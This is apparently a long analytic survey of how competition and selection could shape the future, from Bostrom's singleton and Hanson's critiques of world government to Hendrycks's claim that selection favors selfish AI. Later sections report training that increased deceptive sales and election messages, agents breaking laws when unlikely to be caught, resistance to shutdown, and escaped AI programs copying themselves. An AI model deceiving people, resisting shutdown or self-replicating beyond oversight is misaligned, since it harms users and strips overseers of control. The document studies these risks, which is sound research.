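An institution without serious rivals can protect what it values even when its methods are inefficient. Bostrom thought humanity might need such an institution because, without one, competitors could drive eudaemonic agents to extinction or leave them with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth.

Bostrom counted both outcomes as disasters. A shrinking share for the eudaemonic agents would be a disaster because of the resources their competitors would use up. Strict property rights would protect only what the eudaemonic agents already owned. The agents might claim some new territory, but more efficient competitors would reach most of it first.

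Eudaemonic agents can still gain resources when their share of the economy shrinks. Bostrom writes that the goal is to maximize the total resources they possess, or at least to keep that total above zero. If unconscious robots made the economy a hundred times larger, eudaemonic agents with a tenth of it would own ten times as much as when they owned everything. Bostrom is therefore willing to tolerate most competitors, and worries only about those that reduce the room available for eudaemonic life.

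### Changing which types are fit

Bostrom saw two possible remedies. One is to prevent purely competitive agents from arising, but he thought this could not work by itself. The other is to change the fitness function, the rule that links a type's traits to the number of copies it leaves. Laws and customs already affect that rule, so he rejected the charge that changing it would mean "helping the weak and unfit".

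A government could ban outsourcing, in which uploads buy mental abilities from specialists. But outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks, so Bostrom preferred to tax it and subsidize eudaemonic minds. If an upload that keeps its whole mind earns 100 units a year and one that outsources earns 110, a ban would leave everyone with 100. If the two types are equally common, a tax of 5 on each outsourcer, paid to the others, gives everyone 105, so neither type can multiply faster. The tax can be lower when fewer uploads have kept their whole minds. If only one in ten has, a tax of 1 is enough, and everyone ends up with 109. But the subsidy would also benefit convincing imitations of eudaemonic minds, unless inspectors could detect them.

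Bostrom considered the objection that steering selection doesn't need a government, since people who value eudaemonic living can pay for it themselves. Similarly, governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will consume more now. He gave three reasons to doubt that markets would be enough.

Eudaemonic agents' property may not be secure. Powerful competitors might seize it in a coup or, more subtly, influence governments to pass laws that favor those competitors. Eudaemonic agents could also steal, but Bostrom expected the more productive side to gain on balance.

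Values may also change. If some eudaemonic agents turn into pure competitors, or have offspring who do, at least as many agents must change in the other direction to make up for the loss.

His last reason is free riding. Suppose a million people each value the long-run survival of eudaemonic life at 1,000 units, and a fund of 10 million units would secure it. If everyone gives 10, everyone gains 990. But if one person's gift raises the chance of success by only one in a million, it is worth a thousandth of a unit to the giver, so no one gives. This explains why a market would protect too little eudaemonic life, although people who enjoy such lives would still pay for their own.

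### A power that acts alone

A country could adopt these taxes and subsidies without waiting for others. Bostrom argued that selection would then reappear one level up, among countries, because the policies cost productivity. Imagine two powers with equal wealth. One cares only about growth and grows 3% a year, while the other subsidizes eudaemonic life and grows 2%. After *t* years, the second power's share of their combined wealth is

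1 / (1 + (1.03/1.02)^t)

That is 27% after a century and 0.8% after five centuries. If the powers were populations of uploads, one doubling every month and the other every month and a half, the slower one would fall to 0.8% in about 21 months. A power that foresees this decline may cut its subsidies long before a rival threatens it, so competition could change its policies almost at once.

After five centuries, the subsidizing power is also about 20,000 times as rich as it was at the start, so it has so far lost only in relative terms. Its survival depends on whether a rival with 130 times its wealth can conquer it.

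The example also assumes that subsidies slow growth every year. If they made the second power 10% poorer without slowing its growth, it would keep about 47% of the combined wealth forever. A yearly subsidy does slow growth that comes from reinvested income, as it would for uploads buying hardware for new copies. In an economy that grows mainly through new ideas that spread to everyone, the subsidy might mostly just reduce income. Bostrom allowed that a power whose eudaemonic policies happened to maximize its productivity would lose nothing.

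### A detour through war

If property is insecure, competitors might fight a general war for resources. Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents would be on one side and pure competitors on the other, in which case the less efficient side would be expected to die out. Both kinds of agent might join the same alliances. Advanced minds might even commit themselves permanently to an alliance by letting others scan their minds and by using technology that controls motivation.

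Suppose two coalitions each control 45% of all resources, and eudaemonic agents control the remaining 10%. Each coalition would promise the eudaemonic agents a great deal for their support. If the winning coalition's promises are permanent, the eudaemonic agents who joined it are safe from then on, even though they are less productive than their allies.

In a war between alliances, the agents who joined the losing side may get nothing, the fighting destroys much of what the sides are fighting over, and a doomsday weapon could kill everyone. Bostrom called this route a detour because the winning alliance would amount to a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. He thought it better to create one without the war.

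A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere share and enforce. It could leave most people's lives alone and allow experiments, since it could still step in if one proved dangerous. But it would have to control evolution inside its borders, or some group there might eventually overturn it.

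A singleton that settled other stars could not easily police them. Bostrom suggested building every colonist with a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law to give any offspring the same desire. Safety standards would rise as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. They would have to rise quickly, because if the chance stays at one in a thousand per generation, a line of colonists has a 63% chance of defecting within a thousand generations. If it starts at one in a thousand and halves each generation, the total chance never exceeds one in 500. The singleton could also postpone wide settlement until it could control the colonies.

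### From fish farms to fishing grounds

Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in "Meditations on Moloch", a widely read 2014 blog essay. Moloch, a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children, stands for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value and leaves nobody better off. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farmer installs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then turns his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699. If they all turn their filters off, they all earn nothing again.

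Alexander thought much of what people value had survived such traps partly because resources are temporarily plentiful, bodies have limits, and people can sometimes coordinate. He expected technology to weaken most of these protections. As a permanent solution, he hoped for a superintelligent AI, which he called a Gardener, that would rule over everything on behalf of human values.

People who share a fishery sometimes solve overfishing on a much smaller scale. Drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research, Assadi (2023) describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this in the 1970s. They agreed on a limited number of licenses and divided the waters into numbered spots, far enough apart not to interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved over by one every day, so everybody had a turn at the good spots. The fishers could enforce this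 themselves because anyone who fished in the wrong spot was likely to run into the person whose turn it was.

The fishers in Alanya knew one another and could see who was cheating. Uploads could cheat much more easily by making copies in secret. But Alanya shows that rivals can sometimes escape a trap without a ruler, which raises the question of what Bostrom's "only" covers.

### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

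Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Under this definition, such a future could be good or bad. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers outnumbered foragers, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, most foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose it for humanity.

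Competition could also change people's values before anyone manages to stop it. People might then choose their future freely but base the choice on those changed values, so a singleton that forms late could lock in the outcome Bostrom wanted it to prevent.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a strong advantage for defense over attack.

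A world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force and could forbid practices that help people compete but that nobody wants. Bostrom thought the long-term trend toward larger political units made one plausible. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* uses several theories of international relations to argue that humanity will probably unite under one unless it goes extinct first. Assadi points out that history also supports the opposite prediction, because no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a government lasting a million years would span only a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

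Conquest is another route. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That looks too high, because if a country again outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor, its share would rise from 15% to about 76%. Even then, it might not be able to conquer the others, since a much poorer country can deter attack with nuclear weapons.

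**Coordination.** Separate powers have sometimes solved large problems together, as when they limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Agreements between rivals are harder. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever won, and both know that the first would win 60% of the time. On average, war would leave the first state with 50 and the second with 30, so both do better with any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70. But they may disagree about who is stronger, and neither can safely reveal all its military secrets. Even if they agree, the first state may use its new territory to gain strength and then demand more.

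Technology might help with both problems. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that could reveal only the facts needed for a bargain, money held in escrow that a state loses if it breaks a treaty, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. He also gives a reason to distrust jointly built machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that would appear to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads honestly but would secretly accept fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

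Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, as some writers expect, because the inner workings of a large neural network may be nearly as hard to read as a brain.

**Defense.** If defenders have a strong enough advantage, a group can ignore its competitors. The sea protected some foragers this way before ships could reach remote islands, and Assadi suggests the Andaman Islands as an example. Distance might do the same in space, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Colonists who follow Shulman's plan of racing first and enjoying their resources later would need protection only once they had stopped racing, but they would have to be willing to wait.

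Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control selection depends heavily on his broad definition of the term. A permanent alliance counts as a singleton, so separate powers that coordinate well enough to control selection have arguably created one. The line between an alliance and a government is also unclear. Assadi cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution.

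Defense is the real exception, because a group that nobody can conquer can keep its way of life without any central power. In the two-power example, the subsidizing power would keep its 20,000-fold gain in wealth and could go on protecting eudaemonic life. But defense would not stop its rival from taking everything unowned, so a singleton might still be needed to prevent the loss of opportunity that Bostrom counted as a disaster.

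### Putting numbers on it

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

This product is a lower bound because a world government, for instance, could avoid an evolutionary future but might not do so. Assadi gives no probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With 50% for the first factor and 70% for each of the others, the bound is 24.5%. That figure assumes humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. A 20% chance that it does not would lower the bound to 19.6%.

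Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. Dismissing it takes a little less confidence than this suggests, since someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, even after the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of only 0.8%. But the failures are probably correlated. If no world government forms because people can't trust one another, they will probably find it hard to coordinate in other ways too. If the first condition has a 20% chance of failing, and each later one has a 60% chance of failing once the earlier ones have, the bound rises to 7.2%.

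It is also uncertain whether an evolutionary future would follow if all three conditions were missing. Selection may be too weak or too slow to overcome people's choices, as Yudkowsky argued about corporations. Someone who is 70% sure that it would follow should multiply the bound by 0.7, which reduces 24.5% to about 17%.

### Choices that last

Lasting institutions that could restrain competition might also preserve a bad outcome. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organization Forethought, argues that we can improve the future either by making sure humanity survives or by making the futures in which it survives better. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the essays present the best possible future as a narrow target that humanity would have to aim at deliberately. If that is right, unguided competition probably wouldn't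 lead to the best future, and neither would most world governments.

The fourth essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, discusses how much of the future could depend on this century. MacAskill measures this by the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes differ. He personally estimates that it will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the mechanisms he has in mind, including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, space settlement, and the design of new kinds of beings.

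A singleton could form without a treaty or a war. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that the solar system offers perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim those resources first and then outgrow everyone else. But whoever grew fastest beforehand would be best placed to do this, so competition might decide whose values the singleton had. Hanson's 2008 chapter on colonization argues that our descendants' behavior in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

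A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a LessWrong post about the essay, objected that actors who lock in their values will lose to those who can still change. This is a serious problem for one actor among many, but much less so for a singleton. Hanson makes a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks permanent values would require one power to take over everywhere. Of MacAskill's scenarios, he thinks only a single AI that rapidly improves itself until nobody can resist it might achieve this, and he doubts that will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years.

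### Hanson's objections to global governance

In *Will World Government Rot?*, a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that global governance can prevent wars between states, widen trade, and deal with problems such as global warming. The disadvantages he lists include internal conflict, politicians who compete for favors once there is no outside threat, and a single point of failure for the whole world.

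Hanson also raised the possibility that a world government might rot. Software becomes harder to change as programmers add features, until someone replaces it. Legal systems grow more tangled with age, old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. But a biosphere keeps improving even though its organisms die, and an industry with many firms keeps innovating. Hanson asked whether global governance is more like an industry or a single firm, and left the question open. Decay in firms and software does little harm because something else can take over, whereas the first government of the whole world would have no replacement ready.

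*World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, also on Overcoming Bias, applies the same reasoning to disastrous decisions. When one of many powers destroys itself, through despair or bad judgment, the others take over its resources, but a world government that destroyed itself would destroy everyone. Even a tiny yearly risk becomes serious over the very long periods Hanson had in mind.

A reader objected that the United States and Russia could already do this with nuclear weapons, so it might be safer to have fewer powers with that ability. Hanson's argument depends on whether a power that destroys itself would also destroy the others. Suppose each power has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying itself in any year. If it destroys only itself, ten powers are much safer than one, because nine are left to recover. If any of them would destroy everyone else too, the yearly risk to the whole world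 with ten powers is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the risk from a single government.

In *Our Likely Future Filter* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the main remaining obstacle between humanity and a civilization visible across space is a world government that survives but never lets anyone leave. Such a government might forbid interstellar expeditions for fear that the colonists' descendants would return to fight for control of Earth. Once innovation had run out, it would have little need to change. Hanson also considers a government that sends out colonists under permanent restrictions, much as Bostrom proposed, but finds this unlikely because it "seems crazy hard". If he is right, a singleton that postpones settlement until it can control the settlers might wait forever.

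One reader pointed out a tension in this forecast. Hanson thinks even a severe catastrophe would probably not end civilization for good, because Earth has half a billion years left in which life could recover. By the same standard, a restrictive government would have to last half a billion years to have a permanent effect.

Hanson once took some comfort in the incompetence of existing governments, which don't seem able to manage a whole world. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries that futarchy, his own proposal, could make a world government competent enough to do so. Under futarchy, citizens choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the right long-term goal might take humanity to the stars. If its goal were instead to last as long as possible and keep residents content, it might suppress every rival while its contented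 population gradually died out.

### Tyranny against erosion

Bostrom ended his chapter by warning that a singleton could increase the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime. He therefore separated the question of what to promote now from the question of whether only a singleton could prevent the worst outcomes.

Caplan argued in Econlib (2005) that a global totalitarian state may be harder to outlast than existing ones. A totalitarian state survives only if its next leaders remain loyal. As long as freer countries exist, it must either expose potential successors to outside influences that may weaken their loyalty or fall dangerously far behind. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could avoid that exposure. In a later essay that Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that stagnation could even make it more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easy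 rule to follow. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people who suffered under it also could not move abroad.

Outside rivals punish bad policies as well as good ones. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), writes that when a country stopped its own growth in the past, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A country that subsidized art or leisure would face the same threat. A singleton would have no outside rivals to punish either kind of policy, so the outcome would depend on how well it governed.

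Decay might not end a tyrannical world government. History's decaying states usually had neighbors or rebels ready to replace them. A world government would have no neighbors, and if its surveillance were good enough to prevent revolt, it might decay for a very long time without falling. If it did fall, competition would return, and with it the risk of erosion.

The worse an eroded future would be, the more risk of tyranny is worth accepting to prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that erosion has a 25% chance of happening without a world government and none with one. Let a good future be worth 1, an eroded one 0.1 and a permanent tyranny 0. The expected value without a world government is then 0.775, so creating one is worthwhile only if it has less than a 22.5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If a tyranny is worth −1 instead of 0, the limit falls to about 11%. If a tyranny is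 worth 0 but an eroded future is worth 0.6, as someone who shares Hanson's view of hardworking ems might think, the limit is 10%.

These limits also assume that a world government would succeed in stopping erosion. Assadi suspects such efforts may achieve little. The people most worried about erosion tend to think competition shapes history more than leaders do, and if they are right, attempts to control competition will often fail. He thinks coordination among separate powers may be more promising than a world government. Separate powers could begin with agreements narrow enough to abandon if they went wrong, though competitors could also break such agreements.

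## Selection among competing AI systems

Companies already sell competing AI systems that they can copy quickly, whereas nobody has uploaded a human brain. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection may come to dominate how these systems develop, and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both premises hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build safe ones.

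This reasoning closely resembles Hanson's and Bostrom's, though Hendrycks cites neither Hanson nor Bostrom's 2004 chapter. In all three, competition removes whatever reduces fitness, even if nobody intends it. Hendrycks applied the argument to products that companies build and customers choose, rather than to minds that choose to copy themselves. He worried that people would lose control to machines, conscious or not, whereas Bostrom worried that leisure and consciousness would disappear.

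### Selfish products

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems. The systems vary because companies fit them to different tasks and give them different goals and rules. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their training data or imitate successful rivals. Some systems spread further than others because more people adopt them. Systems can meet these conditions without reproducing themselves. A model that developers train from scratch still inherits from its predecessors if it learns from the same data.

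By "selfish" Hendrycks means behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. A program that takes over a clerk's job is selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand. With such a broad definition, it is easy to show that selection favors selfishness, since almost any successful product displaces something. Dangerous traits, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, are narrower, and he needs separate reasons to expect them.

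One reason is that strict rules limit an agent's options. He imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and others telling theirs not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule can do everything a strict one can, and can also commit profitable crimes. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns 10 and the fine is 50. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine costs 5 on average, so the looser agent gains by taking the shortcut. If the chance is 30%, the fine costs 15 on average, and the looser agent does better by obeying the law too. Its advantage therefore depends on how well the law is enforced, which is consistent with Bostrom's point that laws help determine which types are fit.

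Resistance to shutdown could spread without any plan. If one system is easy to switch off and another has become part of a company's daily operations, the company will probably keep the second longer. Systems that only appear useful could spread too, because people reward answers they believe are right, including answers that agree with their own mistakes.

Hendrycks thought competition was already eroding safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing millions of games, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities their developers had not predicted, some of them dangerous. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but it does not show that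 their systems have become more selfish.

Animals sometimes help one another, so selection might favor AI systems that help people. Hendrycks doubts this. Trading favors works only while people have something to offer, and very capable AI systems would gain more by trading among themselves. Kinship would make matters worse, because AI systems are much more closely related to each other than to us. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards here, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness. It must be smaller, but his conclusion survives, because relatedness between people and machines is close to zero.)

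Hendrycks's argument comes closest to Bostrom's in what he calls fitness convergence. Some AI systems might be able to rewrite their own values and choose to value only their own spread. He expects such systems to outcompete any that keep other values. Shulman's argument about colonists suggests, in reply, that a system with other values could compete just as hard now and act on those values later. But Shulman's colonists can count on the expansion of the universe to end their race, and nothing similar would end competition in a market.

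### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks proposes several remedies and expects none of them to be enough alone. Developers could train a system to follow the decisions of a simulated parliament, in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. AI systems with different goals might form what he calls an AI Leviathan, an alliance against any system that tries to seize power. The alliance would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and the result would be catastrophic if its members joined forces against people.

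Developers who leave out these safeguards may gain an advantage over those who include them. In Hendrycks's example, the leaders of a country at war think that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. If they refuse while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war, so they may reasonably accept the risk. If both sides accept it, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%.

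Hendrycks therefore urges companies and governments to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures". This would accomplish much of what Bostrom's singleton is meant to do, though he doesn't ask for a single power at the top.

He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades and against building systems that can suffer. Rights would limit people's ability to change which systems are fit. As long as people stay in control, an economy run by unconscious machines might be the safest kind. If people disappeared, though, that economy would become the uninhabited society Bostrom describes.

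### Dogs, cats and language models

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will act on AI systems, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

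Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Current AI systems resemble domesticated animals in this respect, because developers decide which systems to build and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large jumps, so traits don't pass neatly from one system to its successor.

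Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argues that developers under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference whether we call the process artificial or natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

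Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many more ways, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that animal breeders knew nothing about DNA either. Breeding without that knowledge sometimes went wrong, though, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

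The comparison with airlines is strongest for harms that customers notice, as they would a plane crash. If an AI salesman slightly misleads a customer who never finds out, the seller loses nothing.

A system that understood how people choose among AI systems might conceal its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to build up selfishness, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

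But breeders often get traits they didn't choose. People bred bulldogs for flat faces, and as a result many bulldogs have trouble breathing. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that people can select only for "external and visible characters". Deception could increase in the same way if it came with a trait developers wanted.

### Breeding models to win customers

El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred.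 In a method they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each person thought of the two versions.

For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 items and tested them on 1,024 others. Another AI model, whose accuracy El and Zou checked against human judgments, looked for false or misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were as follows:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
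|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in every case except Llama's social media posts, though it remained fairly uncommon. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail absent from the product description, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. This happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Real people chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

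The trade-off was less clear-cut than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain increased deception by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

Qwen's deceptive sales pitches increased by about 40%, but it won hardly any more customers, which casts further doubt on the idea that deception spread because it persuaded people. Extra training on sales pitches may instead make a model less accurate regardless of which pitches the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions of the pitches would help distinguish the two explanations.

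Even a modest preference for deceptive pitches could have a large effect if developers repeatedly trained a model on the winning pitches. Suppose 2% of the model's pitches are deceptive, and a deceptive pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches will then be deceptive. If each round of training raises the model's rate of deception to match the rate among the winners, about 11% of its pitches will be deceptive after ten rounds.

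Developers could cancel this effect by catching and discarding about one in six of the deceptive winners. Boudry and Friederich are right that people can easily breed against a fault they can see. But if developers catch only clumsy deceptions, subtle ones will keep spreading. El and Zou's experiment was domestication, since they controlled every step, and they still got a trait they had not asked for.

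### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg looked for inheritance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A developer can download a model, train it further and upload the result as its "child". When the researchers collected their data, IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 146 descendants in a family tree spanning five generations.

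Laufer and colleagues treated each model's description on the site as its DNA. The description includes details such as the license, supported languages and documentation, but not the internal numbers that determine how the model behaves. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than randomly chosen models, as we would expect if models inherit traits.

But two children of the same model tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would have the opposite effect. If each child changes two traits at random out of a large number, it will differ from its parent in two traits and from its sibling in about four. Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same direction. Licenses became more permissive, sometimes departing from the parent's terms. Multilingual models had descendants that listed only English, and documentation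 became shorter and more standardized.

This fits Boudry and Friederich's view, because the changes come from many developers editing models in similar ways. In Price's equation, they belong to the term for differences between parent and offspring. They could happen without any selection among models, even if every model had the same number of offspring.

Hendrycks's argument predicts losses like shorter documentation, which makes a model harder to check. But documentation would also get shorter if developers disliked writing it. The study compares descriptions, so it can't show whether the models' behavior became more selfish.

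### When breeders lose control

Some evolutionary biologists think people may soon lose control of how AI systems evolve. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as fit and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They argue that evolvable AI may soon emerge from present trends and that AI risk researchers have underestimated this possibility.

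The change from breeding to blind selection could be gradual. A company might let its agents copy themselves to divide up work, then let them decide how many copies to make, and later stop checking which ones keep running. The number of copies would then depend on the agents' behavior, although the company would still own the computers.

An escape, in which AI systems copied themselves without supervision, would be more sudden. Boudry and Friederich compare such systems to domestic animals that go feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that an escape would be dangerous. Whether escaped programs founded a lasting population would depend on *R*, the average number of further copies each one makes before somebody deletes it. *R* works like *G* in Hanson's colonization model, so a line with *R* below 1 eventually dies out.

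A population of escaped programs with *R* below 1 could still change before it died out. If 100 programs escape and *R* is 0.9, they will make about 900 more copies in all. Suppose one copy in 10,000 contains a change that raises *R* above 1. The chance that such a copy will appear is then about 9%, and its descendants may multiply without limit. If better security reduces *R* to 0.5, the programs will make only about 100 more copies, and the chance drops to about 1%.

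Müller and colleagues want "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. On these figures, control doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it keeps *R* well below 1. But the figures assume that useful changes are rare accidents. According to Stuff, the paper suggests that a language model could predict what it needs to survive, then find the code and add it. Bacteria similarly acquire ready-made genes from one another. If one copy in 100 succeeded at this, the chance of a dangerous variant would be 63% even with *R* at 0.5.

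Boudry and Friederich would say that a program choosing its own improvements is no longer evolving blindly. They expect superintelligent systems to direct their own development and avoid the waste of natural selection. They may be right, but this wouldn't restore human control. They agree that such scenarios should be taken seriously.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, called the paper by Müller and colleagues important. He thinks evolution is a more convincing route to dangerous AI than instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he explained that selection is known to produce selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked. If he is right, controlling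 the reproduction of AI systems would remove much of the danger, but a single system that had never reproduced could still be dangerous if instrumental convergence is sound.

Szathmáry warned that AI might cause a new "major transition" in evolution and replace or dominate humans. Biologists use this term for changes in what counts as an individual, as when single cells joined to form bodies. In 2025, two other biologists, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, asked instead whether people and AI systems could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the two together. Something similar happened to mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live outside cells.

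A merger with AI systems would not necessarily be good for people. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their genes since merging with their host cells. A merger would also require people to contribute something. In Hendrycks's example of a partnership, corals shelter algae, which pass on as much as 90% of the organic material they produce. He expects partnerships between people and AI systems to be less stable, because the AI systems would eventually do better alone.

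### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose control even if no AI system were selfish and each did exactly what its operator asked. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions that still rely on people will fall behind those that don't.

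The earlier model of wages shows how much bargaining power people might lose. Suppose output is proportional to labor to the power of 0.6, with capital fixed, and that AI workers can do every job. A strike by every human would reduce output to zero if there were no AI workers, but by only 0.6% if there were 99 AI workers for each human.

*Gradual Disempowerment* relates its argument to several similar ones. It quotes a 2023 argument by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate their operations to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. Eventually the automated industries can sustain an entire economy that doesn't need people. This resembles Bostrom's scenario of uploads outsourcing their mental abilities one at a time, except that a whole society is outsourcing its jobs.

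In this version, selection acts on institutions. Firms only have to copy one practice, replacing people with AI, and they can learn it from a competitor almost immediately. The argument doesn't require complex adaptations to accumulate over many generations, so Yudkowsky's objection that corporations copy themselves too inaccurately doesn't apply.

People might keep some power by owning the machines. Hanson expected the owners of capital to get richer in an em economy even as wages fell. But property depends on courts and police, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to protect what they own. It might still do so out of principle or habit. Governments already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, though pensioners can vote and often have relatives who work.

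*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption is hard to defend if disempowerment makes institutions break down, because AI development needs reliable electricity, chip factories and credit. It is easier to defend if institutions keep working well and merely stop serving people.

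### How developers behaved in 2026

Recent decisions by AI developers are a test of how strong the competitive pressure is. If it is as strong as Hendrycks thinks, developers should rarely accept a large disadvantage alone, but they might support limits that also bind their rivals.

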